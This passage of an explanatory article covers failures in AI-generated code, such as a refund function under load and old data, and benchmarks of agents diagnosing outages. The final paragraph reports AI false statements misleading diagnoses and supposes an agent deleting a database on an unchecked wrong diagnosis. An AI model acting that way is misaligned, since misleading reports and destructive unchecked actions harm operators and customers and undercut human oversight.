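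Old data causes another kind of failure. If the shop added the `refunded` field in 2023, earlier orders may hold an empty value there, and Python can't add a number to it. Test orders are usually new, so they have a value in that field.

Under load, a delay elsewhere can cause an outage. Suppose 20 worker processes handle all the shop's requests and a refund normally takes a tenth of a second. If only refunds arrived, the shop could handle 200 a second. If the payment company slows down and each refund takes two seconds, the shop could handle only 10 a second, and customers who just want to look at a product may have to wait. A time limit on each payment request would help, but the function would then have to handle payments that may or may not have gone through.

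A team can test each of these conditions by running two refunds at once, cutting the connection between the payment and the last line, and using copies of old orders with the names removed. But in real systems these conditions also occur together, in combinations nobody has listed.

Gradual releases limit the damage from the remaining faults. If the shop handles 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, a fault that occurs in one request in a thousand will affect about one customer on the first day instead of 100. But there is a 37% chance that it affects nobody that day, in which case the shop may conclude that the release is safe. A double refund produces no error message, so the team would have to compare the payment company's records with its own to notice it.

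### Diagnosing code that nobody wrote by hand

When something goes wrong, an engineer has to find the cause while customers wait. In Undo's survey, leaders said that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their engineers fully understood it. That figure is also an estimate from a survey that a debugging company paid for, but it describes a real problem that measures of coding speed leave out. An engineer who wrote the refund function might recognize a double payment at once, but one who only approved it has to work out the order of events from logs, and the code above doesn't write any.

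Agents can help with this work too, but they did poorly on early benchmarks. In OpenRCA, published in 2025, models had to identify when each of 335 failures began, which component caused it and why, using about 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements from three large software systems. The best combination, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a purpose-built agent, answered 11.3% of the cases correctly. IBM's ITBench tested agents on running systems, where they had to repair faults as well as find them. They resolved 13.8% of the reliability scenarios in its first release.

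Those models are now far out of date, so the scores indicate how hard the job was, not what agents can do in late 2026. OpenAI's agents now do well at monitoring training runs, but noticing that a run is in trouble is easier than finding out why a system with dozens of parts has failed. In such a system, the first symptom may be far from the cause. If the payment company slows down, for example, the shop's product pages may fail first.

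A wrong diagnosis can also prolong an outage. In Undo's survey, 93% of the leaders said an AI's false statement had at some point led to a wrong diagnosis. An agent that can only read logs and measurements can search them much faster than a person, and the engineer can check its diagnosis before acting on it. An agent that can also apply the repair can act on a wrong diagnosis before anyone checks it and, for example, delete a database.
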